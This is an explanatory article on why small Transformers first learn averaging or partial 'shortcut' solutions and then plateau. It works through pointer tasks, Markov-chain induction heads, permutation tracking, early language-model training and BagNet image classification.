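# Shortcut solutions in neural networks: why Transformers learn to average their input and then stop improving

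## How attention can average its input, and what a shortcut is

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. The mixing step, called attention, computes weighted averages. In many small experiments, a Transformer first learns to give every part of the input equal weight, which discards the order of the parts. The training error falls fast, then barely changes for a long time, and in some runs never falls again. Researchers have several names for this stall and disagree about its cause. Their evidence comes mostly from small models on synthetic tasks, so it supports only cautious conclusions about large language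 models.

### Tokens, loss and gradient descent

The input reaches the network as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust (512 numbers in the original base model). The network's weights are all of its adjustable numbers, including those in the embeddings.

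Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, averaged over many examples. When the target is a number, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and target. When the target is a token, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, defines as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. This loss is $\log K$ if the network splits its probability evenly among $K$ candidates, one of them correct, and 0 if it puts all its probability on the correct answer.

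Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives how fast the loss changes with each weight, and each step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data is slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch at each step, which adds randomness, called gradient noise, to every update. Because the method uses only the slope at the current weights, a far better setting some distance away doesn't affect the next step unless the loss already slopes down towards it.

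### One attention head

An attention head takes in one vector per token and produces mixtures of them. Three matrices of weights turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every key. Vaswani and colleagues also divide by the square root of the key's length, to keep the numbers moderate. The result is a score $e_j$ for each of the $n$ tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into weights $\alpha_j$, and the output is the weighted sum of the values $v_j$:

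$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(e_i)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j v_j$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. These weights are called the attention pattern. With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each. If the first score is 5 instead, its weight is 0.99. In uniform attention, all $n$ scores are equal, whatever their value, so each weight is $1/n$ and the head returns the mean of its values.

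A newly initialised network starts close to that case, because its query and key matrices hold small random numbers and the scores are all near zero. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) build on the observation that attention typically starts uniform. If only one token out of 512 matters, it begins with about 0.2 per cent of the weight. A Transformer's attention therefore already averages its input at the first step, and the network only has to learn to use that average early in training.

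Vaswani and colleagues already saw averaging as a drawback of their design, since it blurs positions together. To counter this, they ran several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the base model has eight per layer. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The heads and this network form one layer, and a Transformer stacks several such layers.

### Attention without positions ignores order

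The softmax formula does not use a token's position. Both sums run over all the tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a given query produces the same output when the tokens are reordered. This property is called permutation invariance. In self-attention every token has its own query, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" yield the same three output vectors in a different order. This is called permutation equivariance, and *Set Transformer* (2018) writes it as $f(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$ for every reordering $\pi$. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) contains a proof that self-attention has this property.

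Without position information, attention ignores the order of its input. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) compares an image under such attention to a bag of pixels. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states the limit for formal languages: a Transformer without position information can accept a string only if it also accepts every reordering of it. Attention also loses the number of tokens, keeping only the proportion of each kind. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use the fact that an attention layer gives a token the same output when the whole sequence appears twice, because the repetition doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average.

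Transformers usually restore information about token order by adding a position encoding, a vector that differs from position to position, to each embedding. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves. Language models also have a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, and this mask carries position information too. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) includes a proof that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. For example, a head with uniform attention averages over $i$ tokens at position $i$, so a recognisable first token gets weight $1/i$, from which the model can infer the position.

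Trained models do use this. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and no position encoding still learned each token's approximate position. Encoders trained to fill in blanked-out words did not. NVIDIA left position encodings out of the decoder of a document-reading model partly because a decoder can learn position without them, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025).

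So almost any Transformer in practical use has access to order. Access is not use, though. Suppose each embedding $x_j$ comes with a position vector $p_j$, a matrix $W$ produces the values, and the head attends uniformly. Its output is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W(x_j + p_j) = W\bar{x} + W\bar{p},$$

where the bars stand for means. The second term is the same for every ordering of the tokens. The head has the position of every token in its input, and its output is permutation invariant all the same. (This holds for the first layer; deeper layers can receive vectors in which token and position are already entangled.) The reverse does not follow. A head without position information can weight tokens very unevenly by their content and still be unable to tell one order from another.

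### An example with a pointer

The following task is a hypothetical example. The input consists of $k$ blocks, plus one token called the pointer. A block is a group of tokens that forms one unit of a task, such as a worked example, an action, or an image patch. Here each block is a single number, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The pointer identifies a randomly chosen block, and the network must output that block's number. The loss is the squared error.

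A network that always answers 0 has a loss of $s^2$, the variance. Answering with the mean of the blocks is a little better, because the mean includes the right number with weight $1/k$. With four blocks, the error is three quarters of the right number minus a quarter of each of the other three. Independent variances add, so the loss is $(9/16 + 3/16)s^2 = 0.75s^2$, and for $k$ blocks the same calculation gives $s^2(1 - 1/k)$. No rule that ignores the pointer can do better, because the best prediction under squared error is the expected value of the target given the available information. Without the pointer, every block is equally likely to be the target, so that expected value is the mean of the blocks. Reading the pointer brings the loss down to 0.

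| Rule | Loss | $k = 4$ | $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | $s^2$ | $s^2$ | $s^2$ |
| Answer with the mean of the blocks | $s^2(1 - 1/k)$ | $0.75s^2$ | $0.984s^2$ |
| Read the pointer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 64 blocks, averaging removes 1.6 per cent of the loss, and using the pointer removes the rest. On a loss plot, a network that averages the blocks would be hard to tell from one that outputs zeros.

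Getting from the first row to the second takes no change in the attention pattern. If the head attends uniformly and the network multiplies the mean by a factor $a$, the loss is $s^2\left(1 - (2a - a^2)/k\right)$, which is lowest at $a = 1$. One number has to grow from 0 to 1. Getting from the second row to the third means moving attention. Let the head put weight $w$ on the right block and split the remainder evenly over the others. The loss becomes

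$$s^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}\,(1-w)^2,$$

which falls all the way from the averaging value at $w = 1/k$ to 0 at $w = 1$. With half the weight on the right block it is already down to $0.33s^2$ for four blocks and $0.25s^2$ for 64. No barrier stands between the mean and the right answer, then, but a downhill path can still be a slow one. The speed depends on the gradients of the query and key weights.

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced a closely related task in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. One token at a random position determines the output, and a feature of the tokens themselves, rather than a separate pointer, indicates which one. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) computed the lowest error any predictor can reach on a generalisation of this task in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. If the tokens carry no hint of the position, that error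 is $1 - 1/L$ for sequences of length $L$, the same as in the pointer example with $s^2 = 1$.

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a Transformer on a similar task that uses strings instead of numbers. Each six-character string goes with $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector picks out the right one, so the lowest possible loss is $\log K$ without the selector and 0 with it. The network had four layers and about 600,000 weights. Its loss fell to $\log K$ within a few hundred steps, stayed there for thousands, and then dropped sharply to almost 0. For values of $K$ from 3 to 36, the loss during the flat stretch was $1.01 \pm 0.02$ times $\log K$.

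This is among the clearest matches between a calculated loss and a measured one in the subject. Unlike in the pointer example, the $K$ answers are stored in the network's weights rather than given in the input. The network spreads its output probabilities evenly over them, which need not involve uniform attention.

### Plateaus, local minima and saddle points

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes but is still above the lowest value it could reach. The term refers only to the shape of the loss curve, whatever the cause.

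The loss can be pictured as the height of the ground on a map where each place is a setting of the weights. A local minimum is the bottom of a hollow, where every small step leads up or stays level, even if a much deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Gradient descent that stops at a local minimum stays there unless gradient noise moves it. Near a saddle point, it can slow almost to a halt and later move on.

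*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) illustrates a saddle with the surface $5x^2 - y^2$. If gradient descent starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0.001$ with a step size of 0.01, each step shrinks $x$ by 10 per cent and increases $y$ by 2 per cent. The height, which represents the training loss, falls from 5 to nearly 0 within forty steps. It then stays within 0.003 of 0 until about step 200, because $y$ is still tiny, and passes $-1$ around step 350. If the minus sign were a plus, the surface would have a true minimum instead of a saddle, but the training curve would be practically identical for the first 200 steps.

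Dauphin and colleagues warn that the plateau around a saddle gives the "illusory impression" of a local minimum. They also argue that in a network with very many weights, a level point at high loss is far more likely to be a saddle than a local minimum, because at a minimum the loss must rise in every direction. They supported this with the theory of random functions and with results from a small network trained on shrunken images. This gives us reason to suspect saddles in Transformers, but does not show that they occur there.

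The curvature of the loss distinguishes a saddle from a minimum, because a saddle like the one above has negative curvature in at least one direction and a minimum has none. Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature on the plateau for $K = 20$ and found values from about $-0.005$ to about 2.8. The plateau was therefore a saddle, but the negative curvature was more than 500 times smaller in magnitude than the largest positive curvature. The network reached its first local minimum only at convergence, after it had learned to use the selector.

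Some papers use the term "local optimum" on the evidence of training curves alone. For example, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) concludes that a model is stuck in a "local optimum" because its loss on the middle digits of the product stops falling under standard training. The middle digits still receive gradients at that stage, and the curves fit a saddle point equally well.

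### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Averaging usually does not fit the established meaning of "shortcut" in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data but fails on data of a different kind, like recognising cows by the grass around them. Such a rule is easy to miss because its training loss is low. In the pointer task, a network that averages four blocks still has three quarters of its original loss on its training data, so its rule would be a non-solution in the paper's taxonomy.

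A *shortcut solution* predicts well on the training data without using the structure that defines the task. A *partial solution* captures only part of the task, so the training loss stays above the lowest it could reach. The *averaging solution* is a partial solution that gives every block the same weight and so ignores which block is which.

Many partial solutions don't involve averaging. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small Transformers on simple algorithms. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but did poorly on the sums. In multi-digit addition, the network learned the final carry early because it was an easy part of the task.

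To recognise a partial solution, we need some knowledge of the lowest reachable loss, which is not always 0. Duranthon and colleagues point out that independent noise of variance $\Delta^2$ in the targets adds $\Delta^2$ to the error of every rule, including the perfect one. The designer of a synthetic task can calculate this minimum, but nobody knows its exact value for ordinary text.

Averaging can also be a shortcut solution when the blocks are highly correlated. If every pair of blocks in the pointer example has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging has a loss of $s^2(1-\rho)(1-1/k)$. With four blocks and $\rho = 0.99$, the loss is $0.0075s^2$, so low that the network seems to have solved the task, and using the pointer would barely reduce it further. On independent blocks, the same network has a loss of $0.75s^2$, a hundred times as much.

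## Models that first average or count, and use order later

Even when its input contains only two or three different symbols, a Transformer can learn to count them long before it uses their order. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small Transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly drawn chain, so the network could not store the probabilities in its weights. It had to estimate them from the sequence it was reading, which researchers call in-context learning.

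### Counting symbols in a Markov chain

Edelman and colleagues compared the network with three rules for predicting the next symbol. The uniform rule gives every symbol the same probability. The unigram rule counts how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence so far. The bigram rule looks up the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what came after them. If the current symbol $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, $c_{ij}$ of them equal to $j$, and the chain has $k$ symbols, the bigram rule gives $j$ the probability

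$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

(The 1 and the $k$ are there because all transition probabilities are equally likely before any data come in.)

Shuffling the earlier symbols changes the bigram counts but not the unigram counts. A head with uniform attention can compute the unigram proportions directly. If each symbol's value vector is its one-hot encoding, the mean of the value vectors gives the proportion of each symbol. The unigram solution is therefore the averaging solution for this task, with single symbols as the blocks.

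How much the unigram rule gains depends on the chain. Take two symbols, A and B, and a chain that repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9. It produces long runs of As and long runs of Bs, and over time half the symbols are As. The unigram rule ends up predicting 50:50, which costs $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats per symbol (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The bigram rule predicts a repeat with probability 0.9 and costs

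$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

Counting gains nothing at all on this chain, while using the order more than halves the loss.

If A repeats with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, four fifths of the symbols are As, and the unigram rule lowers the loss to 0.500 nats. The experiments draw both repeat probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives an average unigram loss of $2\ln 2 - \pi^2/12 = 0.564$ nats. These figures assume a sequence long enough for the counts to be accurate.

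| Two-symbol chain | Uniform rule | Unigram rule | Bigram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both repeat with probability 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| A repeats with probability 0.9, B with 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.395 |
| Average over random chains | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

On the random chains, the unigram rule removes about 60 per cent of the removable loss, so the loss curve of a network that counts symbols has a visible step. In the pointer example with 64 blocks, averaging removed only 1.6 per cent.

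The main network had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and it read sequences of 100 symbols. Its loss fell quickly to the unigram level, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped again to nearly the lowest reachable value. Edelman and colleagues plotted the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the amount by which it exceeds the loss of a predictor using the true probabilities. With an alphabet of two symbols, this divergence is about 0.212 for the uniform rule, 0.083 for the unigram rule and near 0 for the bigram rule.

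Other rules might have the same loss as the plateau, so Edelman and colleagues also measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each rule. On the plateau, the predictions were closest to the unigram rule. At the second drop, they moved away from it and towards the bigram rule. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the drops came at different times.

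The attention patterns, which started out uniform in both layers, changed to match. By the end, each position in the first layer attended to the symbol just before it, and the last position in the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Together, the two layers form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier match and uses what came next. During the plateau, shortly before the second drop, the first layer began to attend more to symbols an odd number of positions back, although only the symbol one position back is useful.

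Networks with a single layer never got past the unigram level, even with eight times as much training. Adding feed-forward layers or changing the type of position encoding did not help. The bigram construction in the paper needs two layers, so the cause is probably the architecture. The loss curves alone would not have shown that training these networks for longer was useless.

Longer dependencies produced more stages. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the predictions of a two-layer network with three heads per layer went from uniform to unigram to bigram and finally to trigram, which uses the last two symbols. Networks with one head per layer stopped at the bigram rule, which uses some of the order but not all of it. With more than three symbols, the unigram stage became visible only when Edelman and colleagues lengthened the sequences to 200. Random chains with many symbols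 use them all about equally often, so the unigram rule predicts little better than the uniform one.

### Training data that make counting useless

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram solution helps or hinders the network in learning the bigram solution by changing the training data. They drew the probability $x$ that an A follows an A, then chose the probability that an A follows a B. When they set this second probability close to $x$, the next symbol hardly depended on the current one, and the unigram rule was nearly optimal. When they set it close to $1-x$, A and B became about equally common, and the unigram rule was no better than guessing. The chain that repeats with probability 0.9 is an example. They trained networks on several mixtures between these extremes and tested all the networks on the original chains.

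When the training data made the unigram rule useless, networks learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though counting still helped on the test data. Edelman and colleagues take this as evidence that the unigram solution may delay the bigram solution, and their caution is justified.

Switching to perfectly balanced chains, where both symbols have the same random repeat probability, removes the unigram solution but also more than doubles the gain from using order. On the original chains, a network that already counts symbols can lower its loss by another 0.083 nats by learning the bigram rule. On the balanced chains, the bigram rule has an average loss of 0.5 nats, which is 0.193 below guessing. The network could therefore learn faster on the balanced chains because the unigram solution no longer interferes, or because the signal is stronger. A cleaner test would remove the unigram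 solution while keeping the gain from order fixed.

Edelman and colleagues also trained a much simpler model, with one weight for each look-back distance and a small matrix for pairs of symbols. It can express the unigram solution exactly, but it spent far less time at that solution, if any. A simple counting rule is evidently not enough to produce a long plateau. Edelman and colleagues and later researchers have proved results about how training passes through or gets stuck at unigram solutions, but only for simplified models.

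### Averaging over labelled examples

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to the pointer example than a Markov chain, whose symbols are not interchangeable blocks because each one influences the next. Their network saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same two characters. It had to give that character's label. They drew the labels at random from a set of five for every sequence, so the network could not memorise which character had which label. Each image–label pair is a block, and the third image acts as the pointer.

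The network, a two-layer Transformer without feed-forward layers, first plateaued at 50 per cent accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2$. Guessing among all five labels would give 20 per cent accuracy and a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. The network had learned to restrict its answer to the two labels in its input, but not how to choose between them. Later the loss fell abruptly to almost 0, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and induction heads formed at the same time.

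The plateau loss of $\ln 2$ shows that the network split its probability evenly between the two labels. A network that picked one label at random with great confidence would also be right half the time, but its loss would be far above $\ln 2$. Singh and colleagues confirm that the network tended to put equal weight on both labels. This is the most direct report of an averaging solution among the experiments with interchangeable blocks, though there were only two blocks to average. The even split in Sahasrabudhe's selector task covers up to 36 candidates, but none of them are in the input.

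With more examples in the input, a network can use the blocks without giving them equal weight. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used four pairs of items and labels, followed by a new item that was not among the four. Three different tasks assigned labels to the 64 items, and the network had to work out from the examples which task applied. Accuracy rose in three steps:

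- At 30 to 40 per cent, the network ignored the examples and answered from the new item alone, which leaves one candidate label per task.
- At about 75 per cent, it also attended to the labels of the examples, but not to the items they belonged to.
- At 100 per cent, it combined each item with its label and used the complete pairs.

Minegishi and colleagues explain why labels help even without their items, using a simpler version with only two tasks. No two items share a label within a task, and no item has the same label in both tasks. The new item therefore has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other candidate must be right. With $K$ items, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. For 17 items, the probability is a quarter, which raises accuracy from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Accuracies measured at various values of $K$ closely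 matched the calculation.

At the 75 per cent stage, the network treats the labels as a set and ignores the pairing that defines the task. Its attention is still far from uniform, because it attends to the label tokens and skips the item tokens. The permutation task of Gopalani and Hu has a similar intermediate stage, in which the network copies the right tokens in the wrong order. An experiment can therefore show a network ignoring structure without attending uniformly, or the reverse.

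Minegishi and colleagues also found that the steps in accuracy were much less visible when the network had several attention heads. Different heads developed different circuits in parallel, and accuracy improved smoothly while the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A network may therefore learn partial solutions even when its accuracy curve is smooth.

### Blending actions in a chain of permutations

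In the experiments above, the change in attention is hard to separate from the change in the rest of the network. In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) built a network in which they could follow each change separately. The input gives a starting state and $L$ actions, and the network must apply the actions in order and write out the state after each one. The states are the numbers from 1 to $N$. Each action is a permutation, a fixed rule that sends each number to one of these numbers, with no two going to the same one. The main experiments used $L = 10$, $N = 32$ and a vocabulary of $d = 32$ permutations.

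At each step the network needs the current state, which is the last token, and the next action, which is always $L$ positions back. One attention head is meant to find the action. A separate logic module has a learnable matrix $M_a$ for each action $a$. It averages these matrices, weighted by the attention on each action, and applies the result to the current state.

Forner and colleagues tracked three quantities. The first is the attention on the correct action, averaged over the prediction steps:

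$$A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}\pi_{i,\,i-L},$$

where $\pi_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Uniform attention over the actions gives $A = 1/L$, and perfect retrieval gives $A = 1$. The other two compare the learned matrices with the true permutation matrices $M_a^\star$, which contain a single 1 in each column and 0 everywhere else:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Tr}\left[(M_a^\star)^\top M_a\right], \qquad S = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Tr}\left[(M_a^\star)^\top M_b\right].$$

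$R$ is the average learned entry in the positions where the correct permutation has 1s, and $S$ is the average learned entry in the positions where the other permutations have 1s. A high $R$ means the module has learned what each action does, while a rising $S$ means it is mixing the actions up.

Over 100 runs, $A$ stayed near its starting value of 0.1 for roughly the first thousand passes through the training data. The logic module was already learning during that time, and both $R$ and $S$ rose. Forner and colleagues call the result a mixed heuristic, in which the network predicts the next state by applying a blend of all the actions in the list. Then attention moved to the correct action, $R$ rose sharply and $S$ levelled off.

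Their equations show why the matrices start out blended. While $A$ is 0.1, an update pushes each matrix towards its own permutation with weight

$$A + \frac{1-A}{d} = 0.128$$

and towards the other 31 with a combined weight of 0.872. The right permutation is the strongest single ingredient, at more than four times the weight of any other, but it makes up only about an eighth of the mixture.

The equation for the growth of $A$ contains the factor $A(1-A)(R-S)$. At the start $R$ and $S$ are both 0, so nothing pushes attention toward one action over another. Attention begins to change only once the matrices are somewhat better at their own permutations than at the rest. As $A$ rises, $R$ grows faster and $S$ more slowly, which increases $R-S$ and makes $A$ rise faster. Attention and logic therefore improve together after a slow start. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026)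 has a related result for a formal language. A model that starts from uniform attention cannot learn the task through one gradient step on the attention weights followed by training of the output layer.

Accuracy on the final state stayed at $1/N$, the level of guessing, and then rose steeply to 100 per cent. This makes the change look more sudden than it is, because much of the learning happens before final-state accuracy starts to rise. The network gets the final state right only if it gets essentially all ten steps right. By the approximate formula of Forner and colleagues, a network with 50 per cent accuracy per step gets the final state right 3 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among 32 numbers. With 90 per cent accuracy per step, it gets the final state right 36 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time.

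The network's design also partly determines the outcome. Its embeddings are fixed and identical, so the head can select by position but not by content. Its logic module can only blend matrices when attention is uniform. A standard Transformer has other options, such as ignoring the actions until it can distinguish them. Forner and colleagues say that their model is not a standard one-block Transformer, and consider it plausible, but not established, that less specialised networks go through similar phases.

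### When averaging is the right answer

If gradient descent were generally biased toward uniform attention, attention should stay uniform on a task that uniform attention solves. One such task is MAJORITY, in which the network must report whether a string of 0s and 1s has more 1s than 0s. Uniform attention computes the proportion of 1s, and the answer is yes if that proportion is above one half.

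Experiments from March 2026 tested this with a one-layer Transformer that had a single head, no position encodings and one-dimensional embeddings. A final step averaged the outputs from all positions. The network was trained on strings of length 11 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. In all ten runs, it then classified strings of length 301 without error. No run ended with uniform attention. The attention score was about $+0.55$ between equal symbols and $-0.55$ between different ones, so each token put about three times as much weight on an equal symbol as on a different one.

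This network still counts, since without position encodings it cannot use the order of the string. It just doesn't give the tokens equal weight.

A small calculation suggests how unequal attention weights help. Suppose 1 is coded as $+1$ and 0 as $-1$, and a string has six 1s and five 0s. Uniform attention gives an output of $1/11$, or 0.091, while three-to-one weights give 0.113, about a quarter larger. Close votes are the hard cases, and a larger output moves them further from the decision boundary. This lowers the loss unless the other weights already compensate. With the same one-number embeddings, plain gradient descent did no better than chance, so whether a model learns a counting rule at all can depend on the optimiser.

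The result is evidence against any explanation in which training inherently favors uniform attention. Networks start near uniform attention, and here training moved them away from it even though it would have solved the task. Attention must stay uniform for so long in the other experiments because of those tasks or because the early gradients are so small.

### Language models early in training

For language models, the closest evidence comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), who asked in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* how much of a model's attention they could replace with an average. They mainly studied three models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training.

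For each head and each pair of words in the vocabulary, such as "October" and "was", they measured how much attention a token of one kind gives to tokens of the other on average over a large body of text. These averages form the mean field. Unlike uniform attention, the mean field keeps a head's general preferences, such as a tendency to attend from verbs to nouns, but it loses whatever is special about a particular sentence.

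The difference is substantial in fully trained models. Adler and colleagues used the mean field to predict the average internal vector of each word at every layer. For GPT-2, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.907 with the true vectors, where 1 means identical direction. When they spread the same total attention evenly over all words, the similarity fell to 0.776. For Gemma-2, it fell from 0.830 to 0.666.

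To study training, they used a version of the mean field that depends on the current context. They gave each token in the context its average attention weight, rescaled the weights to add up to 1, and used them to combine the tokens' average value vectors. The result doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. They replaced every head's output with this mean field and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They did this for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65 per cent of positions, and left attention unchanged at the remaining positions.

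Up to about step 100 of training, the replacement raised the loss by at most a few thousandths of a nat, while the models' original loss fell by more than 3 nats. From about step 128, the increase from the replacement grew steeply, and it kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. This growth began after the same amount of text in all three model sizes. A few saved copies of another model, OLMo-2, fit the same pattern.

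These language models learn a great deal in an early phase when the order of the context contributes almost nothing. Attention is also close to uniform in that phase. After adjusting for word frequency, a head's attention varied between words by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, compared with more than 20 by the end.

However, this result resembles the small experiments less than it seems to. The replacement leaves the current token in place, and a model can predict a good deal from that token alone, using word frequencies and common word pairs stored in its weights. If the model makes little use of its attention early in training, replacing the attention will not make its predictions much worse. The experiment of Adler and colleagues therefore does not distinguish a model that averages its context from one that mostly ignores it. In the Markov chain task, by contrast,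 the network's predictions on the plateau followed the symbol counts of each sequence. The language models also had no plateau in their early phase, since the loss was falling fast throughout.

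## Shortcuts that fit the training data but fail elsewhere

A network that ignores how its input is arranged can still fit its training data almost perfectly if the arrangement seldom affects the correct output. Its loss curve then looks good, and the fault appears only when someone tests the network on data where the arrangement matters more.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small fully connected network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects appear in other places, it does no better than guessing, because it learned the objects' locations instead of their shapes.

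A network can classify the training pictures correctly by using at least three different rules. It can use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. No number of new pictures from the same source can show which rule it uses. That requires out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. Each such test detects only the rules that fail on it. For example, moving the objects around makes the location rule fail but doesn't change the number of white pixels, so a network that passes this test may still not use shape.

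The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The researchers also argue that larger datasets don't remove opportunities for shortcuts, because many of them reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

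### Photographs as bags of patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurately a network can classify photographs without using the arrangement of their parts. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the usual "top-5" score counts an answer as correct if the photograph's label is among the network's five best guesses.

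Their network, called BagNet, looks at small square patches one at a time. It turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of features $f(x_p)$, scores those features for every class $c$ with a set of weights $w_c$, and averages the scores over all $m$ patches:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Averaging across patches is the same operation as uniform attention. A network that does this still uses the arrangement of pixels within each patch but ignores how the patches are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

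With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5 per cent, about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each covering about 2 per cent of the 224 by 224 pixel photograph, it reached 87.6 per cent. Earlier methods that counted local features had reached at most 75 per cent. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, from patches showing fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

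Averaging works well here because many patches of a photograph contain evidence for the same label, whereas in the pointer task only one block contains the answer.

BagNet shows that a network can classify ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of their parts, but not that ordinary networks do so. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall layout. People find many of the scrambled photographs hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. In a second test, they masked parts of each picture separately and then together. If a network just adds up evidence from each part, the separate effects should sum to the joint effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more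 accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work on those deeper networks, so the evidence is strongest for VGG-16, which was already an old design in 2019.

### Shape recognition in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks use the arrangement of parts to varying degrees. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test using pictures with the same local texture but different arrangements of parts. A BagNet stayed at chance, which is good evidence that local features alone can't solve the test. Models that scored higher also did better on other tasks that depend on shape, such as recognising objects in noisy pictures.

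This is a better test of arrangement than the common one, which shows a network the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which of the two it names. Results from the common test are easy to misread. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five top-performing networks named the right shape in 35 per cent of trials and the right texture in 27 per cent. They therefore favoured shape slightly, but they were poor at it: people named the right shape in 87 per cent of trials. (The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the people knew which of the two to name.)

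The broadest comparison so far appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. A team led by Biyu He at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of very different designs on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report on the study in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, some versions were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of objects, which kept their details but removed the large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes.

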